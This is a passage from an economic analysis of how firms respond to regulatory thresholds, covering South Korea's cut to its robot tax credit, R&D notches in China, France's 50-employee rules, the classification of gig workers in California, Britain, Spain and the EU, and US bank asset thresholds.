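The abstract of the 2025 version says that affected firms increased employment, but in the revised version the average effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only the unconstrained firms hired significantly more people. Their staff costs didn't rise in proportion, which Braun and her co-authors take as a sign that the new employees were mostly low-paid.

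From these results they conclude that unconstrained firms bought fewer robots, hired workers instead, and spent their capital better. On this view, the old credit had led firms to buy robots that weren't worth the money. The data don't establish this, because total investment by the unconstrained firms did not change and nobody observed which of them bought robots. The results would look the same if the reform had no effect on these firms and they grew faster than their matches for some other reason, adding both staff and sales.

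The study tries to close this gap by isolating the changes in investment that the reform caused and estimating their effect on sales and profits. This works only if the reform changed investment. Economists check this with the F-statistic, which they usually want to be at least 10. For the unconstrained firms it was 0.19, so the analysis gives almost no support to the claim that they reallocated their money well.

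Shorter working hours could also explain hiring without a larger wage bill. In July 2018 South Korea began to limit the working week to 52 hours, starting with employers of 300 people or more. An employer that has to cut overtime may need more people to do the same work for about the same total pay. Matching firms on staff costs reduces this problem, but matched firms can still differ in headcount.

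Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax*, with better records. According to Braun, they used tax returns, which show who claimed the credit. About 5% of small firms and almost 25% of large ones claimed it, and it cut their tax bills by 5.2% to 15%, depending on size. Among manufacturers, the automation credit was worth more than all other investment credits combined.

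Their comparison relies largely on the revenue thresholds between size classes. Like Braun, they found fewer robots and some shift towards labour. Among firms with revenues between 50 billion and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8% while earnings per worker fell. This is close to Braun's estimate for unconstrained firms, but the two estimates cover different groups of firms, so they agree less closely than they appear to.

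Other research on robots and jobs doesn't settle the matter. Jeong and Jo (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, concluded that robots in Korean manufacturing had mainly displaced workers without raising productivity much. Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, used the same official survey of Korean companies and found that firms adopting robots increased employment.

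*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms in Japan had more workers and higher sales one to three years after they adopted robots. A smaller robot credit should reduce hiring if firms add workers along with robots, but increase it if robots replace workers. The Korean average of roughly zero is compatible with some firms hiring less and others hiring more.

### Can a 2% rise in cost explain a 30% fall?

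For a medium-sized firm, the cost of a $100,000 machine after the credit rose from $95,000 to $97,000, or 2.1%. Economists measure how strongly buyers react with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in its cost. Ignoring the minus sign, the Korean figures give

30.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 14

so each 1% rise in cost would have reduced robot installations by about 14%. That is a very strong reaction, especially for machines that a factory plans years in advance.

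The elasticity falls somewhat, to about 11, if the cost also accounts for depreciation, the yearly deductions through which a firm recovers part of a machine's price. Braun values these at $19,459 in today's money for a $100,000 machine. Subtracting them as well brings the cost to about $75,500 before the reform and $77,500 after it, a rise of 2.6%. But small firms kept their credit and presumably bought some of the robots, so the affected firms must have reacted more strongly than the industry average.

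Braun and her co-authors consider the result broadly consistent with earlier research on bonus depreciation, which lets firms take more of their deductions in the first year. They cite Zwick and Mahon (2017), who found that a 20-point increase in the bonus raised eligible investment by 10% to 17%, and Eichfelder and colleagues (2023), who found that ending a 40% bonus reduced investment by 17% to 20%. By Braun's figures, a 40% bonus on a $100,000 machine would be worth about $1,800 in South Korea. On that basis, the result from Eichfelder and colleagues implies an elasticity of roughly 7 to 9. The Korean estimate is high, but other studies have also found investment surprisingly sensitive to tax.

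The estimate for individual firms is harder to believe. The average firm in the sample invested about 6% of its assets a year. Even if all of that investment had qualified, losing two percentage points of the credit would have cost the firm only 0.12% of its assets. The estimated fall in investment is 2.8% of assets, more than 20 times that.

So little cash was missing that a cash shortage, the usual explanation for a large reaction by constrained firms, doesn't explain this one well. The estimate is also sensitive to which firms are included. When Braun and her co-authors kept only the firms that reported both investment and employment, about 80% of the sample, the average fall shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

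Other policy changes probably contributed. The credit was one of many policies that changed after the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye in March 2017. The new government wanted to narrow inequality and make smaller companies more competitive. It reduced research credits for large firms, raised the top rate of income tax, taxed major shareholders' capital gains more heavily, and tightened deductions for inheritances and gifts. It also cut the credit for safety equipment by the same two points in the same year. Because the study often compares a firm in a business group with an independent firm of similar size, the effect of any measure that fell mainly on groups or their owners could be mistaken for an effect of the automation credit.

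Firms may also have reacted to the cut as a sign of future policy. A company that had just read about a robot tax, under a government that was withdrawing tax breaks from big business, could reasonably expect more such measures. Braun and her co-authors allow for this, and cite research in which investment responded strongly to reforms that changed expectations. If expectations mattered here, the reform still caused the fall, but dividing the fall by the 2% would overstate how strongly firms responded to the cut itself. Another government that cut a credit by two points without the headlines should then expect a much smaller response.

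The timing raises a further doubt, because Korean robot installations started to fall in 2017, when firms could still claim the old rates. A firm that knew in August 2017 that its credit would shrink in January had a reason to buy robots early, so robot sales should have been strong that year. In the study's favour, its year-by-year comparison shows Korean and Japanese industries moving in parallel until 2018. But electronics and car makers install a large share of Korea's robots, so the timing of a few big factory projects could affect the totals.

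Japan is also an imperfect comparison because it had its own tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment, and Adachi and colleagues found that the credit led eligible firms to adopt more robots. This probably does not explain the Korean result. The Japanese credit ended in March 2017, which should have reduced Japanese purchases afterwards and made the Korean decline look smaller than it was. South Korea's 16.4% minimum wage increase in January 2018 should also have made the decline look smaller, because it made robots more attractive.

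Government support for small manufacturers could have had the opposite effect. *Digital Technologies and the Labor Market*, from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), uses South Korea's "smart factory" policy to study how firms respond to new technology. If small firms received more support under this policy after 2018, they would have invested more, and larger firms would have appeared to cut back by comparison.

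Still, the suppliers' figures are good evidence that Korean factories installed fewer robots and did not just change what they reported. The change in the credit probably explains part of the decline, since comparisons with Japan and between Korean industries both support this. But a 2% rise in cost is too small to explain the full 30% drop on its own.

### What the study leaves out

Braun's study cannot show whether any firms escaped the cut on paper, because it excludes every company that changed size class between 2014 and 2021. The exclusion makes the comparison cleaner, since each remaining firm was either affected or unaffected throughout. But it also removes firms that shrank, slowed their growth or rearranged their ownership to qualify as small, which are the firms that would show reclassification. Firms that were small all along and deliberately stayed small remain in the sample,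 where they count as ordinary unaffected firms.

The reform made it more valuable to be classified as a small firm. In 2017 a small firm's credit rate was two percentage points higher than a medium-sized firm's, and from 2018 it was four points higher. For example, an electronics company with turnover just under the limit of 100 billion won that buys 5 billion won of eligible equipment a year receives a credit of 350 million won. If it grows past the limit, its credit falls to 150 million won, a loss of 200 million. Before the reform, it would have lost 100 million.

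If the company earns 5% on extra sales, 4 billion won of them makes up for the loss. On these assumptions, the credit alone gives the firm a reason to stay small only if its sales would otherwise have ended up in the narrow range between 100 billion and 104 billion won.

A growing firm can lose more than the credit, however. South Korea reserves many kinds of support for small and medium-sized businesses, and Koreans speak of a "Peter Pan syndrome" among companies that stay small to keep it. The relevant cost of outgrowing the limit is the total value of the benefits that end there, which could be many times 200 million won.

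Two features of Korean law soften the jump. Since 2015, medium-sized firms have had their own class, where previously they had the same status as large ones. The law also let a firm that outgrew the limits keep its small status for three years. A firm that crossed the line in 2018 could therefore expect to keep the 7% rate for most of the period Braun studied, so any effect of the reform on firms' growth might appear only later.

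Firms could also change what they reported by claiming a different credit. A firm could claim only one investment credit for each asset, but it could choose which. Suppose a new production line was both automated and energy-efficient. After 2018 the owner might get more by claiming it as energy-saving equipment, if that credit paid a higher rate. Tax records would then show less spending on automation, even though the factory had bought the same line. The suppliers' count of robots would not change, which is one more reason to trust it over tax returns.

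Disputes over what qualifies have continued since the old credit ended. South Korea now has an "integrated investment tax credit", and Samil PwC (2025), a tax bulletin, includes the question of whether a company can claim it for business servers it buys for use abroad.

### Separating real from paper responses in China and France

Researchers in other countries have distinguished changes in what firms do from changes in what they report by comparing a number that a firm has a reason to adjust with one it has less reason to adjust.

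*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a tax cut for Chinese companies that qualified as high-technology enterprises. From 2008, these companies paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. Among other conditions, they had to spend a minimum share of their sales on research and development: 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. This created a notch, a threshold at which the tax rate on all of a firm's profits fell, so firms just below it had a reason to report more research. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan, for example, had to report 9 million yuan of research to qualify.

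Many companies reported research spending just above the minimum for their size, and unusually few reported slightly less. To find out how much of the research was genuine, Chen and colleagues looked at other administrative costs. Chinese accounting rules counted research as an administrative expense, so a firm could relabel an ordinary office cost as research. If it did, its remaining administrative costs would fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found such a fall exactly at the thresholds. A firm that had really hired more scientists would have had no reason to cut its other administrative costs there.

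Using a model of firms' choices, they estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending. Most of the spending was therefore real, and they estimated that it made firms more productive. They also found that when relabelling is common, a notch can encourage research more effectively than an ordinary tax credit, because a credit pays for every yuan that a firm relabels, while a notch pays nothing to a firm that cannot reach the minimum. ICLE's advice to replace single cutoffs with graduated bands may therefore be right for rules that impose costs but not for those that give rewards.

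In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for large redundancies. Far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the rules reduced national income by 3.4%, partly because productive firms stayed too small.

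That estimate depends on the firms really having 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, argue that many did not. The excess of firms at 49 is large in the headcounts companies declared themselves, but much weaker in figures calculated from payroll records, which list individual workers. A company can easily write 49 instead of 52 on a form, but leaving three people off the payroll is much harder because their pensions and health insurance depend on it.

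Part of the gap may arise because the two sources count part-time and temporary workers differently. But if under-reporting explains much of it, the rules held back French growth less than the first estimate suggests, and more firms escaped their duties. The excess of firms at 49 workers would then be evidence of poor enforcement rather than lost jobs.

The Chinese and French cases also differ in how serious the misconduct is. Leaving employees out of a headcount is evasion if the firm knows the correct number. Moving an engineer's travel costs into the research budget can be evasion, avoision or a fair reading of the rules, depending on what the engineer was doing.

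### The records that would settle the Korean question

South Korea's tax authority has most of the necessary data and could count how many firms reported turnover just below the limit for small firms before and after 2018. The limit varies by industry, so if firms were holding back to remain small, electronics companies should cluster just below 100 billion won and furniture makers just below 150 billion. A cluster at 100 billion won in every industry would more likely reflect a habit of reporting round numbers. Because small status brings so many benefits, some firms would have clustered below the limit even before the reform, so only an increase after 2018 could be due to the credit.

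The count would also help in judging Kang, Lee and Quach's results. A comparison of firms on either side of a revenue threshold works best if the firms did not choose their side. If firms with good prospects had deliberately stayed below the threshold, the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to robots.

A researcher could follow the French example and compare each firm's declared turnover with the invoices its customers filed, to separate slower growth from adjusted reports. The two figures would match if a company had really stopped growing. If it had delayed its December invoices until January, its invoiced sales would drop in December and jump in January. It would be harder to detect a company that passed orders to a friendly company outside its group, but its customers' purchases would move suddenly to a new supplier while its own staff and electricity use stayed the same.

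The researcher would also need to keep firms that changed size class in the sample and record why they changed. A fall in sales, the sale of a subsidiary and a transfer of shares to a relative can all turn a medium-sized firm into a small one, but they call for different responses from a tax authority.

The best evidence on the machines themselves would be suppliers' delivery records matched to each buyer's tax return. If deliveries to a firm stayed the same while its claims for automation fell and its claims for energy-saving equipment rose, the firm changed only its reporting. If deliveries also fell, it bought fewer machines. Statistics Korea has asked companies about the technologies they use since 2017 in its Survey of Business Activities, which could fill some of the gaps. But those data cover only one year before the cut, which is too short to show whether affected and unaffected firms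 had been following similar trends.

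## What happens when the firm chooses the label: gig workers

A company that assigns work through an app writes the workers' contracts, so it decides first whether a driver or courier is an employee or an independent contractor. Anyone who disagrees has to challenge the label afterwards, as drivers, unions and governments have done for years. Their cases show how firms defend a label and what makes them give it up, in much more detail than the Korean tax credit does.

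### What depends on the label

In the United States, federal minimum wage and overtime rules cover employees but not independent contractors, according to Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026). California employees also get unemployment insurance, workers' compensation for injuries, paid sick days and paid family leave, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The passage of California’s Proposition 22 would give digital platform companies*, which argued for treating drivers as employees. Employers pay taxes and insurance contributions for employees that clients do not pay for contractors.

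Misclassification means treating a worker as a contractor when the worker is legally an employee. It can be a mistake, avoision or evasion, depending on what the firm knew and how clear the law was.

Older legal tests weigh many factors, such as how closely the company controls the work, who supplies the tools and how long the relationship lasts. *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, counts 14 factors in Borello, the test California's courts used from 1989. A company can improve its chances of having its workers classed as contractors by changing a few of these facts, for instance by letting drivers decline trips. Neither side can be sure of the result until a judge has weighed all the factors.

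California's newer ABC test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in fact.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A bakery that calls a plumber to fix a leak easily meets condition B, but one that takes on a baker as a contractor fails it, however much freedom the baker has. Palagashvili and colleagues describe B as generally the strictest condition, and it is also the hardest to satisfy by redrafting a contract. Uber tried to satisfy it by relabelling itself, arguing that its business was running a technology platform and that driving passengers was therefore outside its usual course.

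Nobody knows precisely how common misclassification is. Auditors can compare a sample of contracts with the legal test, but they usually pick firms they already suspect, which makes the problem look more common than it is. Audits also miss workers whom a firm pays in cash and never records. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites European Commission estimates that one in five people who work through platforms in the EU is misclassified and that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions. California has less than a tenth of the EU's population and has estimated its own tax loss at up to $7 billion a year, but that figure covers all industries.

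The misclassification rate also depends on the legal test. When California replaced the Borello test with the ABC test, many contractors became misclassified even though their work had not changed.

### California's strict test and the exemption from it

In 2004 the delivery company Dynamex converted its drivers from employees to contractors. In April 2018, in the drivers' case, California's Supreme Court adopted the ABC test for rules on wages and hours. In September 2019 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which extended the test to the rest of the labour code, to unemployment insurance and to nearly all occupations.

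AB5 exempted 57 occupations and industries from the start, including doctors, lawyers and architects. Others then asked for exemptions too. The media company Vox cut 200 freelance jobs, citing the law. In September 2020 the legislature exempted 52 more occupations, including writers, musicians and translators.

Uber and Lyft kept their drivers as contractors. California sued them in May 2020, and in August a judge ordered them to reclassify the drivers. Both companies threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court let them keep using contractors while it considered the case. Meanwhile they campaigned for Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would exempt app-based drivers and couriers from AB5. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Postmates and Instacart had put more than $184 million into the campaign by October, according to the Economic Policy Institute. About 59% of voters approved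 the measure in November.

Proposition 22 made app drivers contractors by law if their companies met certain conditions. In return, drivers received an earnings floor, a health subsidy if they worked at least 15 hours a week, and some insurance. The legislature can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths majority.

A group of drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22, and a trial judge struck it down in 2021. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and in July 2024 the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California*. The challengers argued that voters could not use an ordinary ballot measure to limit the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation. The court ruled only on that question, holding that voters could, and did not decide whether the drivers would be employees under the ABC test.

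### What happened to jobs under AB5

The legislators hoped companies would hire their contractors as employees. If that had happened, self-employment would have fallen, employee jobs would have risen and total employment would have stayed about the same. Palagashvili and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, from January 2011 to September 2023. They left out the exempt occupations and compared California with 15 other states and the District of Columbia, which all kept a less strict test throughout. They used difference-in-differences, as Braun did for Korean robots.

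The study estimated that self-employment fell by 10.5% and overall employment by 4.4%, with no significant change in employee jobs. It then divided occupations into four groups by how common self-employment had been in 2018.

| Self-employment in the occupation before AB5 | Overall employment | Employee jobs | Self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-exempt occupations | −4.4% | −1.7% (not significant) | −10.5% |
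| Lowest quarter | −4.0% (not significant) | +1.7% (not significant) | −2.1% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | −10.6% | −11.5% | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | −7.3% | −5.6% | −27.9% |
| Highest quarter | +1.9% (not significant) | +10.2% | −17.7% |

In the occupations with the most self-employment, where AB5 should have had its largest effect, the result was close to what legislators wanted. Employee jobs rose, self-employment fell and total employment hardly changed. Total employment fell most in the second quarter of occupations ranked by self-employment, where few people were self-employed to begin with and employee jobs fell by even more than self-employment. A law about contractors gives employers little reason to cut employee jobs in such occupations, so something else was probably affecting employment in California.

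The pandemic, which began six months after AB5 passed, is an obvious possible explanation. Palagashvili and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the first one or two pandemic years, but California's recovery could have differed from other states' for longer than that.

The two headline estimates are also hard to reconcile. Self-employed people make up about 9% of the workers in the study's data. If a tenth of them lost their work and nobody hired them, total employment would fall by about 1%, well short of the estimated 4.4%. Most of that fall must therefore come from employee jobs or from the way the method weights small occupations.

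Many of the occupations are also very small. The study counts workers separately for each occupation, state and month, and the average count of self-employed people is 1,573. Each survey respondent represents roughly two thousand people, so that average amounts to less than one respondent. Palagashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was not designed for such fine divisions, and that California and the other states did not consistently follow parallel trends before the law. They ask readers to treat the results with caution.

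The fall in self-employment is more believable than the fall in total employment, because it appears in three of the four groups and is larger where self-employment was common. But it doesn't show what happened to most gig workers, because the survey records only a person's main source of income and so misses someone who has an office job and drives for Uber at night.

Wang and colleagues, in *When Gig Workers No Longer Gig*, examined earnings after AB5 among a different group, freelancers who find clients on the website Upwork. Palagashvili and colleagues object that the client and the freelancer are often in different states, so it is unclear whether AB5 covered a given job, and that the law was aimed at businesses, not at individuals hiring each other. Uncertainty about coverage would usually make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. But many online freelancers are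 writers, editors or translators, whom the legislature exempted within a year, so their earnings are weak evidence about drivers.

### Flexibility and pay under Proposition 22

The platforms argue that employment would take away drivers' freedom to log on whenever they like. A company that pays only for trips loses little if too many drivers are waiting, but a company that pays for every hour has to limit how many can work at once, and will probably schedule shifts. Some drivers would then lose their hours, and others would not want the job. Unions usually answer that employment law does not require fixed shifts. That is true, but the company would still have to pay drivers to wait.

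Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. At the time of the campaign, that was $15.60 an hour, so a driver who spent 20 minutes of every hour waiting for trips was guaranteed $10.40. Drivers also pay for their cars, and the measure's allowance of 30 cents a mile is less than the full cost and excludes miles driven between trips. The Economic Policy Institute reports an estimate by Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, that the guarantee was equivalent to a wage of $5.64 an hour. This is an estimate of the legal minimum, not of what a typical driver earns.

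Later figures for actual pay differ mainly in what they count. In 2022 the research group PolicyLink and Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organisation, put median net pay in California at $6.20 an hour, using records from a small group of drivers. Uber has cited earnings of more than $30 an hour, but that figure counts only time on trips and doesn't subtract expenses. Both kinds of figure can describe similar drivers. A driver who earns $30 an hour on trips, and is on a trip for 40 minutes of each hour, takes in $20 an hour. If driving costs 50 cents a mile and the driver covers 20 miles in that hour, $10 is left, before accounting for any of the benefits an employee would have.

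### Deliveroo's substitution clause

British law has a middle category, the "worker", who has fewer rights than an employee but is entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday and can belong to a union that the company must recognise. To qualify, a person must have agreed to do the work personally. The food delivery company Deliveroo could design a contract around that requirement.

In 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to recognise it for riders in part of north London. The case went to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition. Shortly before the 2017 hearing, Deliveroo gave the riders a new contract that let them send almost anyone in their place without asking permission. Few riders had any use for this, since those who did not want to work could stay logged off. But the committee heard from riders who had used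 substitutes, and found that Deliveroo allowed it in practice. It therefore held that the right was genuine and that the riders were not workers.

The union lost in the High Court in 2018, the Court of Appeal in 2021 and the Supreme Court in November 2023. The Supreme Court held that the riders had no right to collective bargaining under the European Convention on Human Rights, because their right to send a substitute was so broad that it was inconsistent with an employment relationship.

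The same court had ruled against Uber in 2021. Uber's contracts described its drivers as independent businesses that dealt directly with passengers, but Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. The judges gave more weight to those facts than to the contracts. Deliveroo won because it had changed an actual working condition as well as the wording of its contracts, although the change had almost no effect on its business. The human veneer that Yew and colleagues predict for AI systems would work similarly if the person had real power to refuse but hardly ever used it.

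The clause later caused a problem for Deliveroo because some riders rented their accounts to people without permission to work in the UK. In 2024, after government pressure, Deliveroo began requiring riders to register their substitutes.

### How Spain made Glovo employ its riders

In September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a rider for Glovo, a Barcelona delivery company, was an employee. The government then negotiated the Riders' Law of May 2021 with unions and employers, according to the European Training Foundation (2024). The law presumes that couriers are employees if a platform manages their work through an algorithm. Deliveroo left the country later that year. Glovo stayed and made small changes to its app, letting couriers refuse orders and choose their hours more freely, but kept treating them as self-employed.

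Spain's labour inspectors acted against Glovo without waiting for couriers to sue. In September 2022 the labour ministry fined the company nearly €79 million over more than 10,600 riders (Silicon Republic, *Spain hits Glovo with €79m fine for labour law breaches*, 2022). In January 2023 it fined Glovo almost €57 million more over 7,800 couriers in Madrid. According to International Employment Lawyer, the second penalty comprised €32.9 million for breaches of labour law, €19 million in unpaid social security and €5.2 million for employing people without valid work permits. Glovo said it would appeal against both penalties.

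Glovo held out until December 2024, when its German parent, Delivery Hero, announced that the Spanish riders would become employees. Delivery Hero expected the change to cost €100 million in 2025, according to ESM Magazine's *Delivery Hero Faces €100m Earnings Hit As It Hires Spanish Riders*. It also raised its estimate of what the old model might cost in fines, contributions and tax claims from €330–550 million to €440–770 million, according to WageIndicator's *Glovo decides to move to employment based model for delivery riders* (2024).

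If employment costs about €100 million a year, Glovo saved roughly €400 million by resisting from 2021 to 2025, much more than the first two penalties, which came to about €136 million. But the range that Delivery Hero disclosed in December 2024 is entirely above €400 million. The comparison is rough, because some of the claims date from before 2021 and Glovo may win some of its appeals, but it fits the timing of the switch. In July 2025 the Spanish authorities sent Glovo a social security bill of €450 million, which Eurofound's *All initiatives* lists among its platform cases.

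Glovo's head, Óscar Pierre, is also personally at risk of a criminal trial. In September 2026 a judge brought him a step closer to one, on the grounds that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its workers despite court rulings, according to Público's *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo* (2026). His defence had asked the court to close the case and accused the labour inspectors of bias.

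Competitors that followed the law got little help. In July 2025 a Barcelona court dismissed an unfair competition claim brought by Just Eat, which had long employed its riders directly. Spain has pursued other platforms, though, and in March 2026 it was demanding €110 million from Uber Eats (Euro Weekly News, *Spain demands €110m from Uber Eats over ‘false self-employed’ riders*, 2026).

The switch did not end the dispute, because some of Glovo's couriers work for subcontractors that supply it with riders. Eurofound (2026) puts the total at about 21,000 couriers, including both direct employees and those who work for subcontractors. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spain Glovo riders go on historic three day strike over layoffs* reports that Glovo directly employed more than 14,000 in 2025, which would leave about 7,000 with subcontractors. The union CCOO says that 20,000 work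 for the subcontractors alone, and calls these companies shells.

Riders in a fleet may have proper employment contracts, but with a small firm that has little money and does not control the app. By subcontracting, a platform restructures so that riders are correctly labelled as employees, but another firm takes on the employer's duties. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the practice is also common in German food delivery, and supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, to make platforms employ their riders directly. Subcontracting does not always protect a platform from enforcement. In September 2026 Catalan labour inspectors opened proceedings against both Glovo and its subcontractors for continuing deliveries during a heatwave (Europa Press, *La Inspección de Trabajo de Cataluña abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo*, 2026).

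Employing riders has also had some of the effects the platforms predicted. In March 2026 Glovo proposed to lay off up to 750 riders in 60 cities, where it said uncertain demand made salaried riders too expensive. It agreed with the unions on 436 layoffs, about 2% of Eurofound's total, and stayed in nine cities it had planned to leave.

### The European presumption after its deadline

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has tried to extend this approach to all member states. Under Article 5, the law must presume employment when facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities can invoke the presumption themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*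 (2026), so a courier does not have to sue first.

The European Commission's original proposal of December 2021 would have created one presumption of employment for the whole EU. Under the final text, each country writes its own, based on its own concept of employment (Global Workplace Law and Policy, *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*, 2025). Earlier drafts also listed specific signs of control, which the final text leaves to the member states. A list would have made the presumption easier to apply, but platforms could have used it to work out which features of their apps to change. Without one, platforms have fewer specific criteria to design around, but governments have more room to write a weak law. The European Trade Union Confederation therefore urges unions to press for the most worker-friendly version in every country (ETUC, 2026).

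Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In August, Spain was consulting on extending its Riders' Law to all platforms, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación de la Ley* (2026).

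The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. A courier in Berlin generally cannot use it directly against a private platform, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss the deadline, but the amounts are small for a large country. Germany paid €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistleblowers.

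Countries that adopt the presumption do not have to apply it to cases about tax, social security or crime, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, but they may choose to. The exclusion could matter a great deal, because Glovo's largest bill was for social security. If a country adopts only the minimum, a courier suing for holiday pay could rely on the presumption, but authorities claiming years of unpaid contributions would have to prove employment without it.

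### The American federal rule

The federal government has moved in the other direction. On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for deciding who counts as an employee under the federal minimum wage and overtime law. It takes effect on 22 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 rule based on all the circumstances together.

The new rule classifies workers by whether they are in business for themselves or depend economically on the company. Two "core" factors carry the most weight: how far the company controls the work and whether workers can make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production also count. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the rule and said greater clarity would let companies hire contractors with confidence.

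A platform can influence both core factors through the design of its app, for instance by letting drivers set prices or decline trips. The rule limits this by giving more weight to actual practice than to what a contract allows. A right to send a substitute would therefore count for little if nobody used it, though it might still help the company if some riders did. The rule does not change state law, so California's ABC test still applies to companies without an exemption.

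### Why some labels last

A company's label stands until someone overturns it, so the company gains from every year of delay. In Britain the union had to bring the case and persuade the committee that riders were workers, and it lost after seven years. In Spain the inspectors could act themselves, and each inspection added to what the company owed. Who has to challenge the label probably matters more than the wording of the legal test. California had the strictest test in the United States and a court order to enforce it, but Uber and Lyft still had not reclassified their drivers when voters exempted the companies.

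The burden of proof matters most when the facts are mixed. Under a test with 14 factors, a platform can usually find a few in its favour, so a worker who has to prove employee status may fail. If the platform has to prove that the worker is independent, the same mixed facts count against it. Some AI laws, such as the EU AI Act with its compute threshold, use presumptions in a similar way.

Glovo's expected penalties took more than three years to exceed its savings. A firm that expects large penalties can also try to change the law. The Economic Policy Institute cites another Berkeley estimate, that Uber and Lyft would have paid $413 million into California's unemployment fund between 2014 and 2019 if their drivers had been employees, or about $69 million a year. By October 2020, the platforms had spent $184 million on Proposition 22, which is less than three years of those contributions,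 and unemployment insurance is only one of the costs of employing someone.

Few firms can pay for a campaign of that size, but smaller groups also got AB5 changed, and its list of exemptions grew to 109 within a year. The federal test had changed three times in five years when the Department of Labor proposed the latest version, according to Foley & Lardner's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (2026). A company that expects another change has a reason to keep its contractors and wait. In Europe, platforms and unions can now lobby in each country that has yet to adopt the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

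## How many firms stay below a threshold, and at what cost: banks

The United States had more than 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, according to *Over the Line*, a report for Congress (Labonte and Perkins, 2021). Banks regularly publish their total assets, so economists can count those that stop just short of a threshold and estimate what stopping costs them, which nobody could do with a handful of gig platforms. Most of this research concerns the $10 billion threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act. Only a few banks seem to stay just below it at any one time, usually for a few years at most, and many then cross it by buying another bank.

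### What begins at $10 billion and above

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Its manual for examiners ran to 924 pages in 2016, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Durbin Amendment caps these banks' interchange fee, which a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each debit card purchase. The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, with another cent for banks that take steps against fraud. Dodd-Frank originally also required banks above $10 billion to form a risk committee and run a yearly stress test, an estimate of how their capital would hold up in a severe recession.

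In 2018 Congress dropped the stress tests for banks of this size. It also exempted most banks below $10 billion from the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading for a bank's own profit.

The next threshold used to be $50 billion, where the stricter rules for large banks all began. In 2019 regulators replaced it with several higher thresholds. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) describes them. The largest internationally important banks have a separate category with further capital rules.

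| Total assets | Main duties that begin there |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Consumer bureau examinations, capped debit card fees, Volcker Rule |
| $100 billion | Federal Reserve stress tests every two years; rules on holding enough cash and easily sold assets |
| $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress tests every year, the bank's own tests every other year, an extra limit on borrowing |
| $700 billion | The bank's own stress tests every year; unrealised gains and losses on securities count towards capital |

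Regulators measure bank size in different ways. For many of its rules, the Federal Reserve averages a bank's assets over four quarters (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018, *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*). A bank that held $10.2 billion for three quarters would have to fall to $9.4 billion in the fourth to bring its average down to $10 billion. The card fee cap depends on assets at the end of the year, so a bank could spend most of the year above $10 billion, sell some loans in December and keep its higher fees.

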